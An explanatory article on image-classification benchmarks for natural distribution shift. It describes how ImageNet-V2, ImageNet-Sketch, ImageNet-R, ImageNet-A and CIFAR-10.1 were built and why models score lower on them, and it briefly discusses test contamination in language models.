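# Natural distribution shift benchmarks: how ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were built and what they measure

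## What is a natural distribution shift, and why build a test set for it?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". A natural distribution shift benchmark is a set of labelled images for testing classifiers on pictures unlike the ones they learned from. The pictures differ because people gathered them in another way, such as from another website, in another style, or under instructions to photograph a chair lying on its side, not because anyone added noise to make them harder. The best-known of these test sets share classes with ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs that became the standard benchmark for object recognition in the early 2010s. Most of them date from 2019 and 2020, and developers of new vision models still report scores on them. For example, *IronViT* (2026), which introduces a family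 of general-purpose image models, gives results on four of them.

### The assumption behind a held-out test set

The usual way to judge a classifier is to train it on one part of the data and count its mistakes on another. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Researchers use the error rate on the held-out sample to estimate the error rate over all images of the relevant kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the error rate over all such images as L(D), the probability that the classifier mislabels a random image from the distribution D. They write the measured error rate as L(S), the share of mistakes on a test set S. Nearly every published accuracy figure relies on L(S) being close to L(D).

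*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for drawing a conclusion about the distribution D from a test score. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is easy to meet. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy. Keeping the test data independent of the models is harder when a whole field tunes its models against the same images for a decade. Even if all the conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to D. An accuracy of 80% on holiday photographs from one website does not guarantee the same accuracy on photographs from another. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat generalizing beyond D as a matter of external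 validity, meaning that a score should stay reasonably stable when somebody varies the benchmark in ways relevant to the task. Using a shifted test set is one way to vary it.

### ImageNet as the reference point

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means the 1,000-class version from an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images, each with a single label. The organisers found candidate images by searching Flickr and other search engines for the class name and its synonyms in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each image showed the class. Some classes are hard to tell apart, since 120 are dog breeds.

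The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images hidden, and Recht and colleagues note that most papers developed and tested their models on the validation set. In later papers, "ImageNet test set" therefore usually means those 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of them for which the model's first guess is the labelled class. Accuracy on this standard set is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on a shifted set is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The term "in-distribution" is slightly loose because the training images came straight from an existing collection, while the organisers gathered the validation and test images separately, by the same strategy, and randomly split only those images between the two sets.

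A fair comparison also needs the same classes on both sides. Several shifted sets cover 200 or fewer classes, so in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compute ID accuracy on the matching subset of ImageNet. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scores about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ImageNet images from the 200 classes in one of the sets below. Comparing a 200-class OOD score with a 1,000-class ID score would therefore understate the drop.

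### Three ways a distribution can shift

A distribution here is a joint probability p(x, y) over images x and labels y. It factors as p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how common each kind of image is and p(y | x) is how likely each label is given the image. It also factors as p(y) · p(x | y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x | y) describes what images of that class look like. One factor can change while the other stays the same, and researchers name the shift after the factor that changes.

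- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) and leaves p(y | x) alone. ("Covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input feature.) Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of a classifier whose training cats all sat indoors and which then has to recognise a cat outdoors. It is still a cat.
- **Label shift** changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) alone. A bird classifier trained on equal numbers of robins and swallows will meet hardly any swallows in an English January, though a swallow looks the same as ever.
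- **Concept shift** changes p(y | x), so that the same picture gets a different label. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, mention annotators who write "grass" where others write "lawn".

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), for instance, uses "semantic shift" for a changed label distribution, mainly one that includes classes the model has never seen. The distinction still matters in practice. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, engineers can often partly correct for a change in the images or in the class frequencies, for example by giving some training examples more weight. But if p(y | x) changes, the mapping that the model learned is out of date, and neither reweighting nor alignment can guarantee a good result.

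### Natural and synthetic shift

Taori and colleagues distinguished natural from synthetic shift in a way that later work has mostly followed. A shift is natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Their synthetic tests include random noise, motion blur, simulated fog and snow, heavy JPEG compression, photographs repainted in another picture's style, and adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an algorithm computes to make the classifier fail.

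Synthetic shift is convenient because an experimenter can apply it to any image, adjust its strength, and know exactly what changed. With a new source of photographs, the lighting, framing, backgrounds and types of object may all change together, and nobody has a list of the changes. Such photographs are still worth testing on because classifiers in use have to handle this kind of variation.

If robustness to artificial distortions carried over to natural shifts, there would be little reason to collect new photographs. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that it often carried over little or not at all. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. When they trained a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted images as well as clean ones, its error on a new set of paintings, toys and other renditions of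 ImageNet objects fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed (7.9% to 8.0%). But in another of their tests, classifiers trained on street images of North American shopfronts had roughly double the error rate on French shopfronts, and none of the distortion methods helped much.

The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Artificial distortion seems to help when the natural shift affects texture and fine image detail, but to do little when the buildings themselves look different. On this evidence, a model that scores well on synthetic distortions may or may not do well on a given natural shift, and finding out requires collecting the images.

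### Evidence that datasets differ

Well before these test sets existed, Torralba and Efros showed that image datasets meant to be general can be told apart. They trained a simple classifier to play "Name That Dataset", in which it had to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Given only cropped pictures of cars, the classifier still picked the right one of five datasets 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech's cars tended to face sideways, and ImageNet included a lot of racing cars. Car classifiers also did worse outside the dataset they were trained on, with average precision falling from a mean of 53.4% on test images from their own dataset to 27.5% on images from five others.

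Liu and He repeated the dataset-naming game with modern web-scale collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), and their network identified which of three datasets an image came from 84.7% of the time. That figure now looks like weak evidence that the datasets differ in content. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out that 20 human experts managed only 45.4% on the same task, where chance is 33%, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They attribute much of the signal to image resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing. When they grouped the images by content instead, the datasets became nearly indistinguishable. Their criticism concerns very large web collections, however, and doesn't undermine the 2011 car result, because the drop in accuracy on another dataset is real whatever its cause.

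### The main test sets

Between 2019 and 2020, several groups built test sets that were meant either to differ from ImageNet in a chosen way or to match it. Recht and colleagues made ImageNet-V2, Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) introduced ObjectNet in the paper *ObjectNet*. The renditions in the experiment above are from ImageNet-R. Many of the researchers who made it had already released ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019).

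| Test set | Year | Source of images | Images | Classes | Intended difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2019 | Flickr, uploads from about the same period as ImageNet's | 10,000 in each version | 1,000 | As little as possible: a fresh sample by the old procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Google Images, searches for "sketch of" each class | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches instead of photographs |
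| ObjectNet | 2019 | Phone pictures that paid workers took at home | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Mainly Flickr | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites | 7,500 | 200 | Only pictures that ResNet-50 models got wrong |

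All five are attempts at covariate shift, in which the images change but a correct label is supposed to remain correct. Some of the sets also keep class frequencies roughly level by design. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images per class, like the validation set, and for ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues offered their workers the rarer objects more often, which gave a fairly even spread of about 160 images per class. ImageNet-A is less even, with 80 pictures of dragonflies against an average of 37.5 per class, so it also has some label shift. To hold the relation between image and label steady, Recht and colleagues reused the original labelling instructions and task format, and graduate students checked ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A by hand. This relation is the hardest part to control, because if the new annotators are a little stricter or laxer than the old ones about what counts as a "teapot", the new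 pictures also bring some concept shift, and its effect on accuracy is wrongly attributed to the model.

"Natural" means that the pixels in these sets are unaltered, even if the pictures are unusual. Few people photograph a tipped-over chair from above, and ImageNet-A's images were chosen because a particular model failed on them. There are small exceptions. When Wang and colleagues found fewer than 50 usable sketches for a class, they added flipped and rotated copies of the ones they had. ImageNet-Sketch still counts as natural because they did this to reach 50 images per class.

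### What a score might measure

Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on a new test set. The ten-point drop could have quite different explanations, and ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were not all built to investigate the same one.

They could be a sign of overfitting to the old test set. Researchers have spent years keeping the models that did best on the same 50,000 images, so the old score may be inflated (adaptive overfitting) and the new one merely honest. This was the worry behind ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between an old test set S and a new one S′ into three parts:

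L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

Here D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on S has made the old error too low. The second is the distribution gap, which is nonzero if the new images are systematically harder or easier for the model. The last is sampling error, which is small for a set of 10,000 images. An experimenter observes only the total, and so cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap using a single model. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models of different ages, reasoning that later models have had more chance to overfit.

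The loss could also come from spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the class in the training data but don't define it. Wang and colleagues observe that people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can get most of them right from the background alone. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues make the same point about cows and green pasture. A test set that breaks the pairing between class and cue exposes this reliance. ObjectNet breaks it for backgrounds and viewpoints, while ImageNet-Sketch removes colour and much of the texture. Such a test set only has to remove the cue and keep the object recognisable, so its images need not resemble anything a user would upload.

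Most ambitiously, the new score could be an estimate of accuracy in use. In 2011, Torralba and Efros asked whether datasets measure "the expected performance on some real-world task". Barbu and colleagues, who saw performance fall by 40–45% on ObjectNet, concluded that dataset scores are of limited use for predicting how well a model will do on users' own tasks. That is a fair inference about ImageNet scores, but it does not make ObjectNet a better predictor, because its images, such as a kitchen chair on its side, are also a special case. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, a claim about use needs assumptions beyond the measurement, and those assumptions need their own evidence, which has to come from hospitals for a classifier of medical scans and from warehouses for a classifier of warehouse stock.

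## How was ImageNet-V2 built, and why do models score lower on it?

To check for adaptive overfitting, Recht and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet validation set as closely as they could. Every existing model they tested scored lower on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the pattern of losses didn't look like overfitting. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues attributed about 70% of the average loss to a statistical bias in the step meant to make the new images as easy as the old ones.

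### Collecting candidate images

ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues modeled ImageNet-V2 on the validation set, partly because a single source is easier to imitate.

For each of the 1,000 classes, the ImageNet-V2 team searched Flickr for every synonym in WordNet, the lexical database ImageNet takes its classes from, and downloaded up to 100 pictures. When a class had too few pictures, they widened the search in steps. They first added a word from the parent class, then raised the limit to 200 pictures, then allowed a second year of uploads, and finally picked other search words by hand, including translations. This gave them 208,145 candidate pictures.

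Searching for photographs from the same years as ImageNet would have avoided any drift in what people photograph, but ImageNet might already have used most of the good pictures from those years, and a new search could also turn up near-copies of training images that are hard to spot. The ImageNet-V2 team instead used photographs from the following year, 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, starting the day after the final release of the 2012 competition data. They considered one year short enough to keep any drift small.

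They also avoided Flickr's option to sort results by relevance. That ranking may rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and would then favour pictures that such classifiers already recognise. Sorting by upload date removed that risk but returned many similar pictures from single events, such as shots of the same scene at the 2012 Olympics for the gymnastics class "horizontal bar". To remove near-duplicates, they found each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours under three measures of image similarity and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They also checked candidates against the existing ImageNet images in this way, since a classifier that has memorised a training image can label a near-copy correctly.

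### Selection frequency

Many Flickr results for "teapot" are blurred or don't show a teapot. Recht and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort the images, as ImageNet's organisers had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one class, with a definition and a Wikipedia link, and ticked every image that contained the object. Workers had instructions to ignore clutter and occlusion and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it, so it is 0.7 if seven out of ten did.

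The figure depends on the class as well as the picture. Pictures of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Pictures of the class "nail" (the metal fastener) scored much lower because workers confused it with fingernails.

Every grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a closely related one. Recht and colleagues resized the new images and disguised the web addresses so that the old ones would not stand out. They included the old images because they could not reproduce the original labelling process. ImageNet's organisers had accepted an image only if enough workers agreed on it, with a different threshold for each class, but their publications do not give the thresholds. Even with the thresholds, the researchers could not have rehired the workers of 2010 to 2012, and the workers of 2018 might have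 judged differently. Instead, the same workers judged the new images and at least 20 validation images per class, so the researchers could compare old and new directly.

### Three versions of the test set

They used the selection frequencies to draw three test sets of 10,000 images, ten for each class.

For MatchedFrequency, Recht et al. sorted each class's validation images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original teapot images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. When a bin ran out of candidates, they took images from the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the set and made it very slightly easier. For Threshold0.7, they accepted any image with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for TopImages, they took the ten images with the highest selection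 frequency in each class.

They then reviewed every image by hand, next to a sample of validation images from the same class, and replaced those that were wrong, blurred, heavily edited or clearly unlike the originals. At one point, about half the "great white sharks" were replicas. The review took 33 rounds, most of which changed few images. They ran no classifier on the images until the review was finished, so that existing models could not influence the choice. Because a review like this can shift the distribution, they also tested the unreviewed first draft and found the same large drop.

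| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

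Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose labelled class is among the model's first five guesses. The changes are averages over models, relative to the original validation set. "ImageNet-V2" on its own normally means MatchedFrequency, the only version meant to reproduce the validation set.

The three sets share an image source, a pool of workers and a standard of correct labelling, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That is about as wide as the range among all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom in computer vision. The choice of how to select images therefore changed the scores about as much as years of research on better models had. Recht and colleagues say they could have built an even harder set from correctly labelled images that more than half of the workers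 had selected.

The selection frequencies in the table don't explain the drops in accuracy. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so by this measure all three new sets should be at least as easy. But models lost almost 12 points on MatchedFrequency, and 3 points even on Threshold0.7, where the average was far higher than 0.71. Either selection frequency misses something that makes images hard for classifiers, or the measured frequencies were wrong.

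### How far accuracy fell

The best model in the study, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% top-1 accuracy on MatchedFrequency. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. A classifier of a kind used before deep learning also lost 11 points, from 35.1% to 24.1%. In top-5 accuracy, the best model dropped from 96% to 90%, which puts a 2018 system between the competition winners of 2013 (89%) and 2014 (93%). On this basis, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* equates the loss with about five years of progress.

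The losses were very regular. For the convolutional networks, a straight line predicts the new top-1 accuracy from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model with 60% accuracy on the original set gets 46.4% on the new one, a loss of 13.6 points, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%, a loss of 11.4. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. A toy model in which each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty can reproduce a linear trend. The rankings hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first to third, a closely related model rose from fourth to first, and AlexNet stayed at 64th.

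### Was it overfitting?

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a generalization gap, which is their term for sampling error. Sampling error is too small to explain a loss of 12 points, because even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about two points either side of the measured accuracy. The loss must therefore come from the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap or both.

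If the cause were adaptive overfitting, the newest models should show the largest losses. Suppose a team tries a hundred settings of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set. Part of its lead is luck with those particular images, and the luck doesn't carry over to new ones. The next team starts from that model and does the same. Over the years, scores on the old images would keep rising while scores on new images levelled off, so the slope of the line should be below 1. Models that ranked high because of tuning should also drop behind less tuned ones on the new images.

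Recht and colleagues found that the newer, more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images. The slope of new accuracy against old was 1.11, so a gain of ten points on the old images went with about eleven on the new. The models' ranking also barely changed. The work that raised ImageNet scores therefore also made models better at recognising pictures that nobody had tuned on.

This argument has a gap, which Recht et al. acknowledge. Overfitting could lower every model's accuracy by roughly the same number of points, which would shift the whole line down without changing its slope or the models' ranking. Testing for this would require leftover images from the original collection run, split off at random and kept unused for years, and Recht et al. knew of none for ImageNet. They suggest that the makers of future datasets reserve such a "super hold-out".

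Another experiment by the ImageNet-V2 team makes it less likely that overuse of the validation set raised every model's score by the same amount, but doesn't rule it out. The team held out 50,000 training images, retrained a ResNet-50 without them, and used them as the validation set. Across five different held-out batches, top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7%, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation images and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. If overuse had made the validation images unusually easy, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out training images. The test is imperfect because researchers also tune their models to fit the training images, and because those images come partly from other search engines.

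There are two possible explanations for why a decade of reusing the test set did so little damage. One is that researchers may ignore small improvements, and so informally follow a rule like that of the Ladder, an algorithm Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions. The Ladder reveals a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, which gives competitors little chance to exploit accidents of the test set. The other is that the networks people train are so similar that luck has little effect when choosing among them. Recht and colleagues say their results give little reason to prefer either explanation.

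That left the distribution gap as their leading hypothesis, and they suspected the human annotation in particular. They had already seen accuracy change substantially across their three versions of the dataset, depending on which correctly labelled images they selected using the workers' votes.

### CIFAR-10.1

The same paper also replicates CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures from web searches. Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from the same collection to make a test set now known as CIFAR-10.1. Because every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, they could look up the search word behind each one and match the mix of subtypes within a class. For "airplane", the most common search word was "stealth bomber".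 One author then took the role of the original student labellers, and another checked the choices as the original researchers had.

On the new CIFAR-10 test set, all 34 models lost between 3 and 15 points of accuracy. Better models lost far less than weaker ones. The best fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, and each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.69 extra points on the new one. CIFAR-10 experiments take little compute, so people have probably tuned on its test set more than on ImageNet's. Accuracy on the new test set still didn't level off as accuracy on the original rose, which is therefore stronger evidence against adaptive overfitting than the same pattern on ImageNet.

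What did cause the CIFAR-10 drop is less clear. The authors tried several explanations:

- Re-tuning an older network's training settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to only 85.8%.
- About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, mostly easy ones, but this explains at most one point of the loss.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data lifted accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.
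- A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

They also asked nine graduate students to label the images in each set that were hardest for models. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The researchers did not make this comparison for ImageNet. These experiments are small (the network trained to tell old images from new had 3,200 training images), and they don't prove that the two sets are equivalent. They do suggest that the new images are harder for classifiers because of a subtle difference that has little effect on people.

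### The bias in the matching

Engstrom and colleagues tried to explain why models scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet even though the selection frequencies had been matched. Their explanation starts from the fact that a measured selection frequency is only an estimate. Each image has a true selection frequency s, the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and asking ten workers gives a noisy estimate ŝ. For an image with a true value of 0.75, the estimate will typically be off by more than 0.1.

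Readings that are too high and readings that are too low cancel out across all the images, but they stop cancelling once somebody uses the readings to choose images. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. Someone who wants a subset of pile B that matches pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that came up heads each time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so, so a large enough pile yields plenty of apparent matches. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones over those ten flips, but about half of them would land tails if flipped again.

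Many of the Flickr candidates were poor pictures of their class, whereas ImageNet's organisers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture with an observed selection frequency of 0.8 is therefore more likely than a validation picture with the same frequency to be a mediocre picture that happened to be shown to lenient workers. Matching the two sets on observed frequency lets in new images whose true selection frequency is lower, and these images tend to be harder for models. The average of 0.73 that Recht and colleagues reported could not reveal the problem because they calculated it from the same votes they had used to pick the images.

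A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and those of ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans further towards 1. Each image gets n votes. To match the two sets, one accepts a candidate that k workers ticked with a probability proportional to how much more common k votes are in ImageNet than on Flickr. For these distributions, that ratio is proportional to k + α. An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. The part that grows with s turns the Flickr distribution into the ImageNet one, as intended. The constant α takes no account of how good the image is, and simply lets through a share of the Flickr distribution as it stands. The matched set is then a mixture:

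n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers per image, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the "matched" set is distributed like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. The average true selection frequency is 0.57, compared with 0.60 under exact matching. Using forty workers per image would raise the ImageNet share to 91%, but no finite number of workers would raise it to 100%. These values of α and β are only illustrative, and the real distributions have a different shape.

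### Measuring the frequencies again

If this account is right, workers voting afresh should find the ImageNet-V2 images harder to recognise than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image, in the same kind of grid. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original validation images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, which put ImageNet-V2 4.5 points lower. In the earlier votes it had been two points higher.

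Both averages are well above the 71% and 73% from the earlier experiment, probably because the workers were more careful and the grids contained more good pictures. Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on past tasks. They cite a study by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti in which 16.4% of unscreened workers reported having had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of screened workers. Nobody told the workers which images came from which set, so better workers should have raised both averages without creating a difference between them.

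The difference could also have come from the new set-up, so they looked for the bias in the original votes too. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, which makes the readings noisier, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched on five votes and set the others aside, the chosen images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used for matching and 0.69 on the rest. When they first used separate votes to remove the weakest candidates from the Flickr pool, the matched set had almost the same measured selection frequency as before, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. The bias would produce all three results. The two-point difference in the held-out votes is smaller than the 4.5 points in the new data, but they point out that a difference in averages is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. For example, careless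 workers who tick nothing shrink the difference between the averages without making the images any easier for a classifier.

### How much of the drop remains

The next step was to translate selection frequencies into accuracy. The quantity of interest is the accuracy a model would have on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's:

A = ∫ E[f(x) | s(x) = s] · p₁(s) ds

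Here f(x) is 1 if the model classifies image x correctly and 0 if not, the expectation is the model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) is how common that frequency is in ImageNet. A is therefore the model's ImageNet-V2 accuracy at each level of recognisability, averaged with ImageNet's weights. Nobody can observe s, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated A in three ways. The uncorrected gap for their set of models was 11.7 ± 1.0 points.

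| Method | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| Use the readings from 40 workers as if they were exact | 5.7 points |
| Jackknife: see how the estimate changes when one worker's votes are left out, and correct for the bias this implies | 4.6 points |
| Fit smooth curves for the true frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency, allowing for noise in the votes | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The 5.7-point figure is probably too high, because 40 votes are still noisy and treating the readings as exact repeats the original mistake in a milder form. Even this crude correction removes half of the gap. The preferred figure of 3.6 points rests on stronger assumptions about the shape of the curves, although it reportedly changed little when the curves were made more or less flexible. It also uses only the new votes, because the original data's ten votes per image were too few for these methods. The direction of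 the correction is therefore well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

Some of the remaining 3.6 points may have a similar origin. A few workers tick many pictures and others tick few, regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise that the correction leaves out. ImageNet's pictures also had to satisfy workers around 2010 and then got high marks from later workers, while ImageNet-V2's pictures only had to satisfy the later workers. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as a good picture of a teapot, for example, ImageNet's pictures passed a stricter test. Any remaining gap could come from a real difference in content or from overfitting.

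The correction also lowers the slope for this set of models from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that better models lose less accuracy on the new images. This removes part of Recht and colleagues' case against adaptive overfitting, but the main part still holds, since a slope of about 1 means that progress on the old images carried over in full. The interval extends down to 0.92, so gains on the new images may have been slightly smaller than on the old ones. Overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount could now explain a drop of only about 4 points, instead of 12.

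A score of 72% is still an accurate measure of how a model does on the ImageNet-V2 images, and the set is still usable for comparing models on slightly less recognisable photographs. But the 12-point drop is no longer evidence that models fail on images equivalent to the old ones.

### Replication in language models

Researchers have since used replication to look for overfitting in language models, where the danger is greater because test questions can end up in training text from the web. Inspired by the ImageNet study, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people to match GSM8k, a popular school mathematics test. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, and they solved slightly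 more of the new problems than of the old in 15 minutes. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, retired its leaderboard, *Math*, in January 2025, by which time the best models on it scored between 95% and 97%. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, objects that researchers cannot tell from such a gap whether models memorised the questions, trained on the same style of problem, or faced two imperfectly matched tests. The gap on ImageNet-V2 is ambiguous in much the same way. Other recent work looks for memorisation more directly. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination test that flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8k problems in four small open models, but none in a variant that kept the wording and redefined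 the arithmetic operations. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input, and that the ranking of models changes when such items earn no credit.

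## How were ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A collected?

ImageNet-V2 stays as close to ImageNet as possible, while ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R replace ordinary photographs with drawings, paintings and toys. ImageNet-A contains only ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, so low scores on it partly result from this selection.

### Searching for sketches

Several sketch datasets existed by 2019, but none had ImageNet's classes and size. To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 classes, with the colour filter set to black and white. They took 100 results per class and deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

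This procedure was much simpler than ImageNet-V2's, and the ImageNet-Sketch paper describes no votes by crowd workers and no second review. Some faulty images remained in the dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused the drawings for ImageNet-R, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected.

Sources disagree on how many images ImageNet-Sketch contains. The original paper gives 50,000, or 50 for each class, as do GitHub's *ImageNet Sketch* page and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch*. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, count 50,889, as does TensorFlow's *imagenet_sketch* catalogue entry, although that entry also gives 50 per class, which would make 50,000 across the 1,000 classes. The original results fit the larger number better. One network in the paper classified 6,123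 sketches correctly and scored 12.04%, which implies about 50,850 images. The difference is under 2%, too small to matter in most comparisons.

### The training method behind the test set

Wang and colleagues wanted the sketches in order to test a training method, patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), which penalises a network for relying on small patches of an image. The early layers of a convolutional network describe each patch with a list of numbers. PAR adds a small second classifier that tries to name the object from a single patch's numbers, and does so at every location. This patch classifier learns to guess as well as it can. Meanwhile, the main network learns to minimise

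loss of the main classifier − λ × average loss of the patch classifier

The minus sign rewards the network for making the patch classifier less accurate, and λ sets how much this counts relative to ordinary accuracy. If the method works, the network can no longer identify a dog from a tuft of fur alone, and its later layers have to combine many patches into an overall shape.

Testing this required images in which colour and texture help little. In a smaller experiment with seven classes, PAR raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 54% to 62.6% on sketches, but only from 87.7% to 88.6% on photographs. The effect was much weaker at ImageNet's scale. AlexNet, which scores 56.5% on ImageNet, scored 12.04% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Five more rounds of training with PAR raised this to 13.06%, and the best variant, which also used extra data augmentation, reached 15.01%.

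PAR recognised 1,617 sketches that AlexNet had missed but missed 1,098 that AlexNet had recognised, for a net gain of one point. The gains included a stethoscope that AlexNet had labelled a hook and an Afghan hound that it had labelled a mop. The losses included drawings of keyboards with missing keys, which PAR classified as crossword puzzles. These examples fit the idea that PAR uses more than local detail, but the researchers picked them by hand.

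The test set has been more influential than the method. The results table on GitHub includes a ResNet-50 that scored 30.9% after training on images altered to make texture less useful. Models trained on web images, which include drawings, have since scored far higher.
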